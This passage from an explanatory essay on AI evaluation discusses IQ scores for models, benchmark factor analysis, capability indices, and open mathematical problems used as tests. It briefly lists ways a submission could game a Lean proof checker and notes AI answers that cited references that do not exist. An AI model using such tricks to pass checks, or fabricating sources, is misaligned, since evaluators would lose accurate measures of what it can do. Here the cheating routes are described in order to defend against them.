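To find 100 people at that level in a random sample, Hoeflin would have needed to test about 100 million. He instead tested readers who volunteered, and used the scores they reported from earlier tests to estimate how rare their results were. The psychologist Roger Carlson, who reviewed the Mega Test in 1991, found the approach inventive but objected that Hoeflin had read too much into weak data. People who enjoy hard puzzles are not a random sample, and those with disappointing earlier scores may not report them. Home testing also makes it impossible to know who had help.

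Measurement error matters more at the extremes. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.9, meaning that 90% of the variation in its scores reflects real differences between people. The best estimate of the true score of someone who scores 171 is then 100 + 0.9 × 71, or about 164, because a very high score usually includes some luck. An IQ of 164 is about ten times as common as one of 171. Even with a perfectly reliable test, testers would need to show that people at 171 do something better than people at 160, and there are too few people at either level to study.

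Famous IQ scores are often even less reliable. Riot IQ's *Who Is Chris Langan?*, published by a company that sells IQ tests, traces the IQ of 195 attributed to Langan to a 1999 profile in *Esquire*. According to the profile, about one person in a hundred million scores that high, but on the usual scale that rarity corresponds to an IQ of 184. A later television programme had him tested and reported that his score was off the charts. As Riot IQ points out, reaching a test's ceiling doesn't show how far above it someone is. Some even higher figures come from an older method that divides a child's "mental age" by the child's real age. One is the 228 long attributed to the columnist Marilyn vos Savant, which can't be read as a rank among adults.

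### What happens when AI models take IQ tests

An early trial gave ChatGPT the verbal parts of a standard clinical test. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* reports that it reached the maximum score on Similarities, which asks what two things have in common, and on Information, which tests general knowledge. It also did extremely well on Vocabulary. A large vocabulary is a sign that a person learns readily from what they read and hear. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read, so the same answers are much weaker evidence of how well it learns.

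The website TrackingAI has since tested many models on abstract puzzles. Its public set is an online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with IQs in the top 2%. According to Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), the test has 35 picture puzzles, which TrackingAI puts into words for models that cannot see images. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may ask up to ten times and score the latest answer. It also has a second, unpublished set of puzzles.

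CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the model scored 136 on the public puzzles and 116 on the unpublished ones. On the normal curve, about one person in 122 scores at least 136, and about one in seven scores at least 116. Contamination could explain the gap, since the public puzzles had been online for years, but the unpublished puzzles may also be harder. To separate the two explanations, TrackingAI would need to give both sets to the same people and check whether they get the same IQ on each.

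By July 2026, scores on the unpublished set had caught up with o3's public score. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports 136 for several versions of GPT-5.6, the first models to pass 130 on that set, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 130. 凤凰网科技's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026) says models had already reached the 140s on the public set. It also calls 130 the "genius" line and says only about 1% of people score above it, but on a normal curve 2.3% do.

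Several versions of GPT-5.6, including one that works from images, got the same score. They may all have failed the same few items, or their score may be close to the ceiling of the unpublished set. The public test, from Mensa Norway, has a ceiling of 145, and two models were already tied there in April 2026.

How TrackingAI presents the puzzles can affect the score more than the choice of model. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* lists the April results on the public test, including eight models that appear in both formats.

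| Model | Puzzles as pictures | Puzzles in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 145 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 139 | 133 |
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 133 | 145 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 132 | 141 |
| GPT-5.3 | 109 | 136 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82 | 130 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 110 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks below 88% of people when it is given the pictures and above 98% when it is given a description of them. Much of the work of solving such a puzzle is noticing which features matter, and a description that mentions the number of dots and the direction of an arrow already includes some of those features. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 145 with pictures but 73 with descriptions. Given its high score with pictures, the low score is more likely due to a fault in how it received or answered the questions than to poor reasoning.

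Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports a similar reversal for GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 130 on the unpublished puzzles and 73 on the public ones. The 73 is identical to GPT-5.4 Pro's score, so Money.bg may have mixed up the two models. If the figures are right, contamination can't explain the gap, because the model did worse on the puzzles it could have seen.

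School exams that rank people also can't measure differences in ability above their maximum score. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra earned all 450 points on an evaluation based on South Korea's university entrance exam, according to The Korea Times' *GPT-6 Astra aces Korean college entrance exam* (2026). The next four models scored between 445 and 448.5. The questions and answers were already public, but even a new exam with the same maximum couldn't show how much better Astra might be than the models just below it.

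### The case for a single number

The best practical argument for reporting an IQ is that people understand roughly what it means. Few readers know whether 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 is good, but most know that an IQ of 136 is well above average. A familiar scale also lets them follow progress without learning about a new benchmark every few months.

There is also a statistical argument for reporting a single score. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. Charles Spearman observed this in 1904 and proposed a single general factor, g, to explain it. If AI systems' scores on different benchmarks are correlated in the same way, one number could summarise many of them with little loss of information.

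In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tested this on 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, using their scores on 14 benchmarks. Scores were available for only 42% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. He applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. For 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, this sum captured 90% of the variation. In human test batteries, the figure is typically 40% to 60%.

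Much of that 90% reflects the passage of time. A group of children aged 5 to 15 would also show a very strong general factor, because the older ones do better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend by release date, the share fell to 77%, which is still high. He also reports that Ilić and Gignac had earlier found 66% across 591 models. They preferred to call the factor "achievement" rather than intelligence, because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than the ability to handle new problems.

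The general factor seems to have weakened as models became more specialised. Krakauer repeated the analysis within four periods, using four benchmarks.

| Release date | Models | Average correlation between benchmarks | Variation captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
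| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He suggests that models trained to reason at length began to separate from those that mainly recall knowledge, so AI ability was spreading into more dimensions rather than collapsing into one. That may be true, but four models can't establish it, as he acknowledges. With four models, even four unrelated benchmarks would on average give a first factor that captures between 50% and 71% of the variation. By the last period, the best models were also close to the maximum score on several of these benchmarks. Once most scores are above 90%, the remaining differences are largely noise, and noise in one benchmark doesn't correlate with noise in another.

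After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. But all five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. This forces the average correlation towards −1/4, whether or not the models specialise. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and programming.

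A single overall index is therefore a reasonable summary of how models released up to 2024 did on these benchmarks. But this does not justify calling the index an IQ, which requires a connection between the machine's results and the human ranks.

### Whether the same score means the same thing

That connection depends on measurement invariance, which means that a person and a machine with the same ability have the same chance of passing each item. In the two-parameter model of item response theory, this requires every item to have the same difficulty and discrimination for people and machines.

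A model's "IQ" can depend on the mix of items in the test when the items' relative difficulty differs between people and models. Suppose a test has 35 items, 20 on number patterns and 15 on rotating shapes. Every item has a difficulty of 0 for people, but for AI models the number patterns have a difficulty of −2 and the rotations +2. A person of ability 0 gets an average of 17.5 items right, and a model of ability 0 gets about 19.4. If the publisher changes the mix to five number patterns and 30 rotations, the person still averages 17.5 but the model averages only about 8. The model's "IQ" would fall sharply even though neither its ability nor the human norms had changed.

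Testers can check for this by matching people and models with the same total score, then comparing which items each group passes. The check requires many models, and versions of one model tend to share the same faults, so ten versions provide much less evidence than ten independent models. Testers can't run the check on a superintelligence, because no person scores high enough to match it. Invariance within the human range would be encouraging, but testers would still have to assume it holds above that range.

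Sühr and colleagues objected in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) that researchers had treated high scores on human tests as evidence of human-like traits without validating that the tests measure those traits in AI. Psychologists calibrate such tests on people and base them on theories about people, so nobody knows in advance what they measure in a machine. The objection is strongest against calling a score a measure of "intelligence", and weaker against using it to predict success on similar puzzles, which it may still do.

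In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged AI researchers to prove their systems on human IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied in 2012 with *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, which cited a program that Sanghi and Dowe had described in 2003. The program had fewer than 1,000 lines of code and scored close to the human average on several IQ tests, but it contained only routines for common question types and could do nothing else. A person with an average score can also hold a conversation and find the way home. IQ tests don't measure these abilities because nearly everyone who can take the test has them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted tests for machines to start from the mathematics of computation, as SuperARC later did.

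Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault, in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, draw a different conclusion from the same kind of result. They regard o3's IQ score of 136 as absurdly inflated, and blame the weight that IQ tests give to knowledge and speed, in which models far exceed people. But they believe that a perfect test of human intelligence would work for models too, so an absurd result for a model shows that the test is also flawed for people. This goes too far, because a test can rely on facts about human minds and still be a good test of them. A quiz on everyday objects, for example, could be an excellent way to detect memory loss in elderly patients but useless for assessing a database.

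There is also some evidence for a shared scale. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that people and AI models tend to fail on the same simple additions and anagrams, when researchers choose a good measure of difficulty. Such correlations make a shared scale more plausible for those tasks, but they do not establish invariance, which requires the chances of success to match, not just to rise and fall together.

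An average score can also hide uneven abilities. Aguilera Briones describes a test battery for AGI based on the same theory of mental abilities as many modern IQ tests. Models were strong in areas with plenty of recorded knowledge but critically weak at storing new long-term memories. Suppose a system scores 145 on nine abilities and 55 on the tenth. Its simple average is 136, the same as GPT-5.6's score, but it could be hopeless at any job that needs the tenth ability. Such a profile would be extremely rare in people, because human abilities are correlated.

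In November 2026 the blogger thezvi described another example of this unevenness in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but no set of 35 pattern puzzles would reveal such a weakness.

### An index fitted to many benchmarks

An overall number doesn't have to refer to people at all. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

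expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the published scores at once. This lets researchers compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests.

Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, A and B. An older model scores 50% on A and 12% on B. According to the formula, its capability equals A's difficulty and is 2 units below B's, so B is 2 units harder than A. A newer model takes only B and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above B's difficulty. It is therefore 3 units ahead of the older model and should score about 95% on A.

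Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It chose those two values, so they can't be read as IQs, though they look like them. An IQ of 150 is a rank among people, reached by about one in 2,300.

The index has no upper limit, which is a big advantage for testing very strong systems. If a new model does much better than GPT-5 on a hard enough benchmark, it gets a higher number, even if both models are already better than any person. Both would get the same IQ. Ratings from contests between models also have no upper limit.

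In practice, the index still needs benchmarks that the best model sometimes fails. If a model solves all 50 items on the hardest one, we can be 95% confident that its true pass rate is at least 94%. With α at 1, this places the model at least 2.8 units above the benchmark's difficulty but gives no upper limit. The fitted value then depends on the extra assumptions the statistician has added to keep it finite.

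Wrong answer keys also compress the top of the index, because the formula sets a perfect system's score at 100%. If 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, the formula places a model that can solve 99% of the items about 1.8 units too low. The statistician can correct for this by letting the curve level off at 95%, but only if someone has measured the error rate.

The index also can't show by itself that any model is better than people. A tester could rank a group of experts as though they were another model, but this brings back the problem of invariance, because a benchmark can be harder for people than for machines. Using the index assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's ability. A model that improves greatly at mathematics but gets worse at planning may move up if mathematics helps on most of the benchmarks.

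### Scales that rate what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* takes another approach, which is to measure a system against ratings of what each task demands. A language model follows a written rubric to rate each test item on 18 scales, giving it a level from 0 to 5 or more for abilities such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge. Testers then measure how a system's success rate falls as the level rises, and can take the level at which it succeeds half the time as its ability. Adding another model to the comparison can shift a fitted index, but it doesn't change this result.

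Such a scale doesn't need people to define its top levels. Romero and colleagues give the example of measuring short-term memory by how many two-digit numbers someone can remember. A machine that remembers 10,000 is clearly beyond any person, and we can say by how much. But levels on different scales aren't comparable, so nobody can tell whether level 4 in attention is as impressive as level 4 in reasoning.

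Romero and colleagues try to solve this by tying the levels to the share of the world's population that could pass. If p is that share, the item's level L is

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and an item that one in 1,000 can solve is at level 3. The original scales assumed a base of roughly 10 for every ability. To check it, Romero and colleagues did the following:

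1. They collected text-only items with known human success rates from international school tests, two sets of reasoning tests and a benchmark of simple tasks.
2. A language model rated each item on the 18 scales.
3. Language models estimated what share of all living people would pass each item, given a description of who had actually taken it and how many of them had passed.
4. For each ability, they kept the items on which it was the highest demand, or tied for highest, and averaged the estimated difficulty at each level.
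5. They fitted a straight line to those averages. Its slope m gives the base, B = 10^m.

The bases turned out to be very different. The second row in the table is volume, roughly the amount of material in a task.

| Ability | Base | Level 5 means one person in | Same rarity as an IQ of | Level of the best of 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 10 | 100,000 | 164 | 9.9 |
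| Volume | 32 | 34 million | 181 | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 1.4 million | 172 | 8.1 |
| Metacognition (judging one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 13,500 | 157 | 12.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 3,450 | 152 | 14.0 |

The last three columns follow from the formula and the fitted bases. A system at level 5 in everything would be about one in 3,450 for knowledge and one in 34 million for volume, so a chart showing both at the same height would badly mislead readers. For comprehension the base was close to 1, which means people did about as well on items with high ratings as on those with low ones. For social understanding the line sloped the wrong way, probably because too few items were difficult.

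The upper levels are almost entirely extrapolated. The data come mostly from tests for schoolchildren and the general public, where an item is useful only if a fair share of people can pass it. No test in the collection could show that only one person in 34 million can pass a given item.

The estimates of the world's success rates are also hard to trust for very hard items. Romero and colleagues checked the method by giving language models the results for part of a sample, such as its younger members, and asking them to estimate the success rate in the whole sample. On one set of reasoning tests, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points. That is excellent for an item that half of all people can solve, but for one that only one in 1,000 can solve, an error of 3 points would turn 0.1% into 3.1% and move the item from level 3 to level 1.5.

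On international school tests in mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points, and the predictions correlated with the real rates at about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' own success rates, without any adjustment, correlated at about 0.83. The language models' adjustments therefore seem to have made the predictions worse on these more culturally varied tests, which is a bad sign for a method meant to cover the whole world. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the models have Western biases and think better models and data can overcome them.

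Even a perfect calibration could not extend past the best living person. For levels beyond those in the last column, p would have to be smaller than one in 8.2 billion, and the scale would have the same problem as an IQ of 250. The rubric could still describe harder tasks, such as keeping track of ten times as much material, and a system could still pass or fail them. A tester should therefore report the system's level on the rubric and use population data only to show where people fall on it.

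Those human marks should be based on real data. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault object that most benchmarks give a single figure for "human performance", because a model that scores 20% better than the average person might be at the 60th percentile or above every genius. They would prefer the full distribution of human scores. Where this is impractical, they ask for results from at least two groups at different points in the distribution, an estimate of where those groups fall, and test conditions as close as possible to the model's. For a claim of superintelligence, one group should be leading specialists, and the report should give each specialist's score, because an average would not show how well the best of them did.

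## Using problems nobody has solved

Leading specialists are a demanding comparison group, but once a system beats all of them, their scores can't show by how much. Testers can go further by asking questions that no specialist has answered. Nobody can leak the complete answer to an open problem if nobody has it, and a correct solution would be the first known.

Old open problems also come with a record of human effort that no tester could afford to fund. A problem that a whole field has worked on for decades is the closest substitute for the ten-year team in Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, although its experts were not coordinated and spent most of their time on other things.

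The fact that a problem has gone unsolved is informative only if people have seriously tried to solve it. The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues 1,217 of them on a website, including 652 that were still unsolved in August 2026. Bloom has criticised the use of his list as a benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only simple modifications of well-known techniques. Solving one of those may show only that nobody had spent much time on it.

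A problem listed as "open" may already have a published solution. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had done useful work by finding existing papers he had missed, but it had not made a mathematical discovery.

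### What replaces the answer key

Testers who don't know the answer to a problem must still be able to recognise a correct one. This is possible when the problem asks for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a network with an unusual combination of properties. Two benchmarks, HorizonMath (101 problems) and Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems (50), consist of such problems, and a program checks each submission.

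Adamczewski and Bloom point out several weaknesses in this approach. It excludes most research mathematics, which involves proving general statements. HorizonMath can accept a formula because it matches a known number to many decimal places, which is strong evidence but not proof. The checking programs are hard to write, and in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs could not reliably identify a correct solution.

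Some of the objects may not exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of its 50 problems are unsolvable in the form it asks for. A system that solved every solvable problem would therefore score between 60% and 90%, and nobody could tell that it had reached the maximum.

Formal proof avoids most of these difficulties. It works like this:

1. Someone writes the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which every mathematical statement has one exact meaning.
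2. The system submits a proof of the conjecture, or of its negation, with every step spelled out.
3. A program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic.

A false conjecture is still a usable item because the system can prove its negation. An item is unsolvable only if neither the statement nor its negation follows from Lean's basic assumptions. That is possible for some famous problems, but the risk is much lower than 10% to 40%.

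The tester also has to prevent cheating. A submission might redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, add the conjecture to the assumptions, or switch off the kernel's checks. FrontierMath Erdős uses Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. It compiles the proof in isolation, checks that the statement and all its definitions match the tester's copy, and runs everything through the kernel again. Testers still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the software that isolates them.

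Most of the remaining risk is in the first step, because Lean checks the statement as written, which may not be what the mathematician meant. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0. If someone copies a formula from a paper without allowing for this, the formal version can be false for a few small numbers, and a system can disprove it in one line without disproving the original conjecture.

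Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. Erdős problem 741 concerns the "density" of certain sets of numbers, a term that can mean at least three things. An AI agent disproved one version and proved another, while a third remains open. Researchers had tried the agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. It resolved nine, which came from seven problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of those problems as unambiguously solved.

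SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that a mathematician must therefore still confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem and judge whether the answer matters. This takes little work compared with refereeing a proof, since most of these statements are short.

Formal marking can also underestimate a system, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are different skills. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes as simple to explain and mathematically deep. The proof took 18 pages. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it depended on a deep theorem that nobody had added to Lean's library. A system that found the 18-page proof but ran out of money before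 finishing the Lean version would score zero.

### What GPT-6 Astra solved

Bloom chose 68 of the 652 unsolved problems for FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026. He wanted problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. Volunteers and Google DeepMind staff had already written 50 of the formal statements. AI drafted the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, though Epoch AI says that its own staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

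Each system got one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. The systems had no internet access, but they could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

A score of two out of 68 is compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4% to 10%, so on its own it barely distinguishes Astra from the other systems. Repeated runs give much better evidence. Including attempts outside the official test, Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. The official results don't show how the other systems would do with more attempts, because a system with a 50% chance of solving each of those two problems would still miss both a quarter of the time.

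Astra's most striking result did not count towards its score. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is to find how small N can be if n different whole numbers, none larger than N, are chosen so that every selection of them has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 qualify, with N equal to half of 2ⁿ, and 3, 5, 6 and 7 lower N from 8 to 7. Erdős conjectured that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and the best known construction had brought it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if n is large enough.

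The solution cost $405, over the limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software had charged the model at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, about half the true price. Epoch AI later recalculated the costs and removed the solution from the score. The software had also shown Astra the wrong balance during the run, and Astra might have used its budget differently if the balance had been correct.

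In the additional attempts, Epoch AI gave Astra larger budgets and varied the harness. This brought the total to five solved problems, at a cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The first two solutions cost about $10,000 each, including failed attempts, and the next three cost nearly $70,000 each. Some of the extra money went to solving the same problems again, so each new solution actually cost somewhat less.

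The 68 items are not fully independent either. Three of them concern the smallest number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has an item for each. One discovery could earn three points, more than Astra's official total. Another seven items concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of members have the same sum, and Adamczewski and Bloom admit that a single insight might conceivably settle all seven.

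### How quickly the problems run out

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems solved 17 of the 68 problems, a quarter of the benchmark, in the two months to 29 October. OpenAI solved many of them with a single release in October.

Future models may be trained on those solutions. Epoch AI plans to compare such models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended. This would keep the comparison fair, but removing the 17 solved problems would leave only 51, and every earlier system has failed those. A later model could improve considerably and still score zero.

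The tester can't tell in advance how far out of reach the remaining problems are. Bloom chose them partly for their apparent difficulty, but a famous problem can sometimes be solved by a small change to an old method that everyone overlooked. On a conventional test, failing an item that others pass shows that a system is weaker than they are. When nobody has solved an item, failure could mean that the system is slightly too weak or far too weak. Open problems are therefore much better for confirming exceptional ability than for measuring how far a system falls short.

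### Five faults in announced solutions

Most of the evidence that AI can solve open problems comes from company announcements. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with formal proofs. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result, but that it did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

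Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, found four faults in this kind of evidence in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom report them as follows:

- **Reporting bias.** Companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
- **Cost.** They often leave out how many attempts they made and how much computing they used.
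- **Human help.** Skilled mathematicians may have steered the model, and outsiders can't see the prompts.
- **Contamination.** Much of the solution may already have been in the literature.

Epoch AI adds a fifth, that different systems don't attempt the same problems under the same conditions, so announcements can't show which system is best.

A controlled benchmark fixes four of the five flaws, but not contamination. Its designers choose the problems in advance, report every result, cap the spending, keep people out of the run and give every system the same task. Adamczewski and Bloom address contamination separately by choosing open problems, so a system can't copy a known solution, though it could still assemble one from published pieces. They acknowledge that experts may need a long time to decide whether a proof contains a new idea.

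Deciding who solved a problem has also become harder. Epoch AI used to credit AI with a solution to one of its Open Problems only if no person had helped. In September 2026 it added a "human + AI" label, after several cases where people had directed an AI step by step towards a solution they probably would not have found without it.

### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results and include claims about some famous problems. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says the company widened its evaluation this way after the model saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks.

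In the release, OpenAI addressed some of Tao's criticisms by disclosing how many problems it had tried and an average cost per result, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The 9% or so obtained by dividing 372 by 4,000 is not a success rate because, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and one group can contain solutions to several problems.

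OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts or the cost of each result. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the work. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, which would let other developers try them and give everyone a better idea of their difficulty.

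Errors surfaced within a day. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which draws on Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one wrong sign. The mistake invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others. Because the manuscripts build on each other, one undetected error could invalidate several results.

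Engadget reports that OpenAI's mathematical advisory group confirmed the results, but International Business Times Australia reports that the group has not endorsed them. The second account fits better with the withdrawals and with a company representative's statement that OpenAI had published about half of the results without fully verifying them.

At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof. That would be about 156 results if each of the 372 groups has one main result. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors that may be serious.

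Finding those errors will take many people. First Proof, whose organisers already know proofs of their problems, used 30 referees for 39 AI solutions in its second round. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would need about 550 referees, or about 320 if formal proofs cover 42% of them. Poor writing adds to the work. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the texts he looked at cited other people's work better.

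The manuscripts are good evidence that the model can solve many open problems, since the formal proofs alone account for a large number. But any precise score based on the manuscripts would be unreliable, because outsiders can't yet tell how many of the other claims are right.

### The mathematicians' letter

A month before that release, 25 leading mathematicians published an open letter about AI companies competing to solve famous problems. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their central objection, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or properly crediting earlier work.

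This objection to measurement has limited force, because even a proof that nobody understands shows that the system could find it. But the letter does affect which claims the test can support. Mathematicians also choose questions, explain their ideas and build theories that others can use. Counting solved problems measures none of this, which matters if someone claims that a system is better at mathematics than the best mathematicians. Bloom found Astra's solution to problem 1 natural only after he recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), but the official score would be the same if the proof had taught him nothing.

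The complaint about credit also matters to testers. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI announced in September that 10,000 AI agents had settled a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. Whoever is right, the dispute shows that parts of a solution to an open problem can leak, because people close to solving it have notes, drafts and chat logs.

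OpenAI says its results will speed up mathematics. With the October release, it promised workshops and conferences to help people understand them, and better explanations and citations in future papers. These promises partly address the letter's complaints about exposition and credit, but not the worry about pace. The Association for Human Mathematics has since asked mathematicians to stop working with the company.

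### Unanswered questions from online forums

Few subjects have anything like Lean. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to use unsolved questions from a much wider range of fields, including history, science fiction and old computers. They took the questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites.

The dataset started with about three million unanswered questions. Rules on age, views and votes cut these to 33,916, all at least two years old and with no answers at all. AI models then removed questions that looked vague, subjective or too easy, leaving 7,685, and human reviewers chose the final 500. A question can pass the filters because it is hard, or because the few people who know the answer never visited the site where it was posted.

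Because they had no answer key, the researchers used a series of AI checks, which they call a validator, to discard bad answers before people looked at the rest. A model first guesses the question from the answer alone and compares its guess with the real question. It then looks for errors of fact and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It repeats each check three times, and a single unfavourable verdict rejects the answer.

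| Model | Answers accepted by the validator, of 500 | Accepted answers that people checked | Confirmed correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 (15.0%) | 46 | 4 |
| o3 | 44 (8.8%) | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 (5.0%) | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 (5.0%) | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11 (2.2%) | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 (1.4%) | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 6 (1.2%) | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |

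The validator accepted at least one answer to 144 of the 500 questions. Human reviewers managed to check 91 of these and confirmed solutions to ten, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist. The checked sample probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they were, because reviewers can reject a bad answer faster than they can confirm a good one.

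The yield is low mostly because so few of the answers being checked are correct. Nie and colleagues had tested the same validator on about 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Their percentages imply that it accepted 22 of the 64 correct answers and about 49 of the 432 wrong ones, so 31% of the accepted answers were right. Suppose the questions are harder and only 20 answers in 1,000 are correct. At the same rates, the validator would accept about seven correct answers, reject the other 13, and accept about 110 wrong ones, so only 6% of the accepted answers would be right. As the questions approach the limit of what models can do, nearly all the answers that reach the human reviewers are wrong.

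Those rates are uncertain because the exam's answer key has many errors. If the validator accepted a correct answer that contradicted the key, Nie and colleagues had to count that as a mistake.

The validator runs on OpenAI's o3, so it may favour answers from OpenAI's models. In the exam trial, simple AI judges overrated answers from their own company's models, but the full series of checks largely removed this bias. On the unsolved questions, people confirmed seven of the 85 accepted answers from OpenAI's models (8%) and four of the 21 from other companies' models (19%). Favouritism would produce this kind of difference, but the numbers are too small to establish it.

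Nie and colleagues also found that the ranking of models changed erratically from one validator to another, and they sensibly advise against building a leaderboard on validators alone. They tested models from 2025, so the scores are little guide to current systems. The difficulty with validators will persist with newer models because it comes from how rare correct answers are.

### Letting the system set the questions

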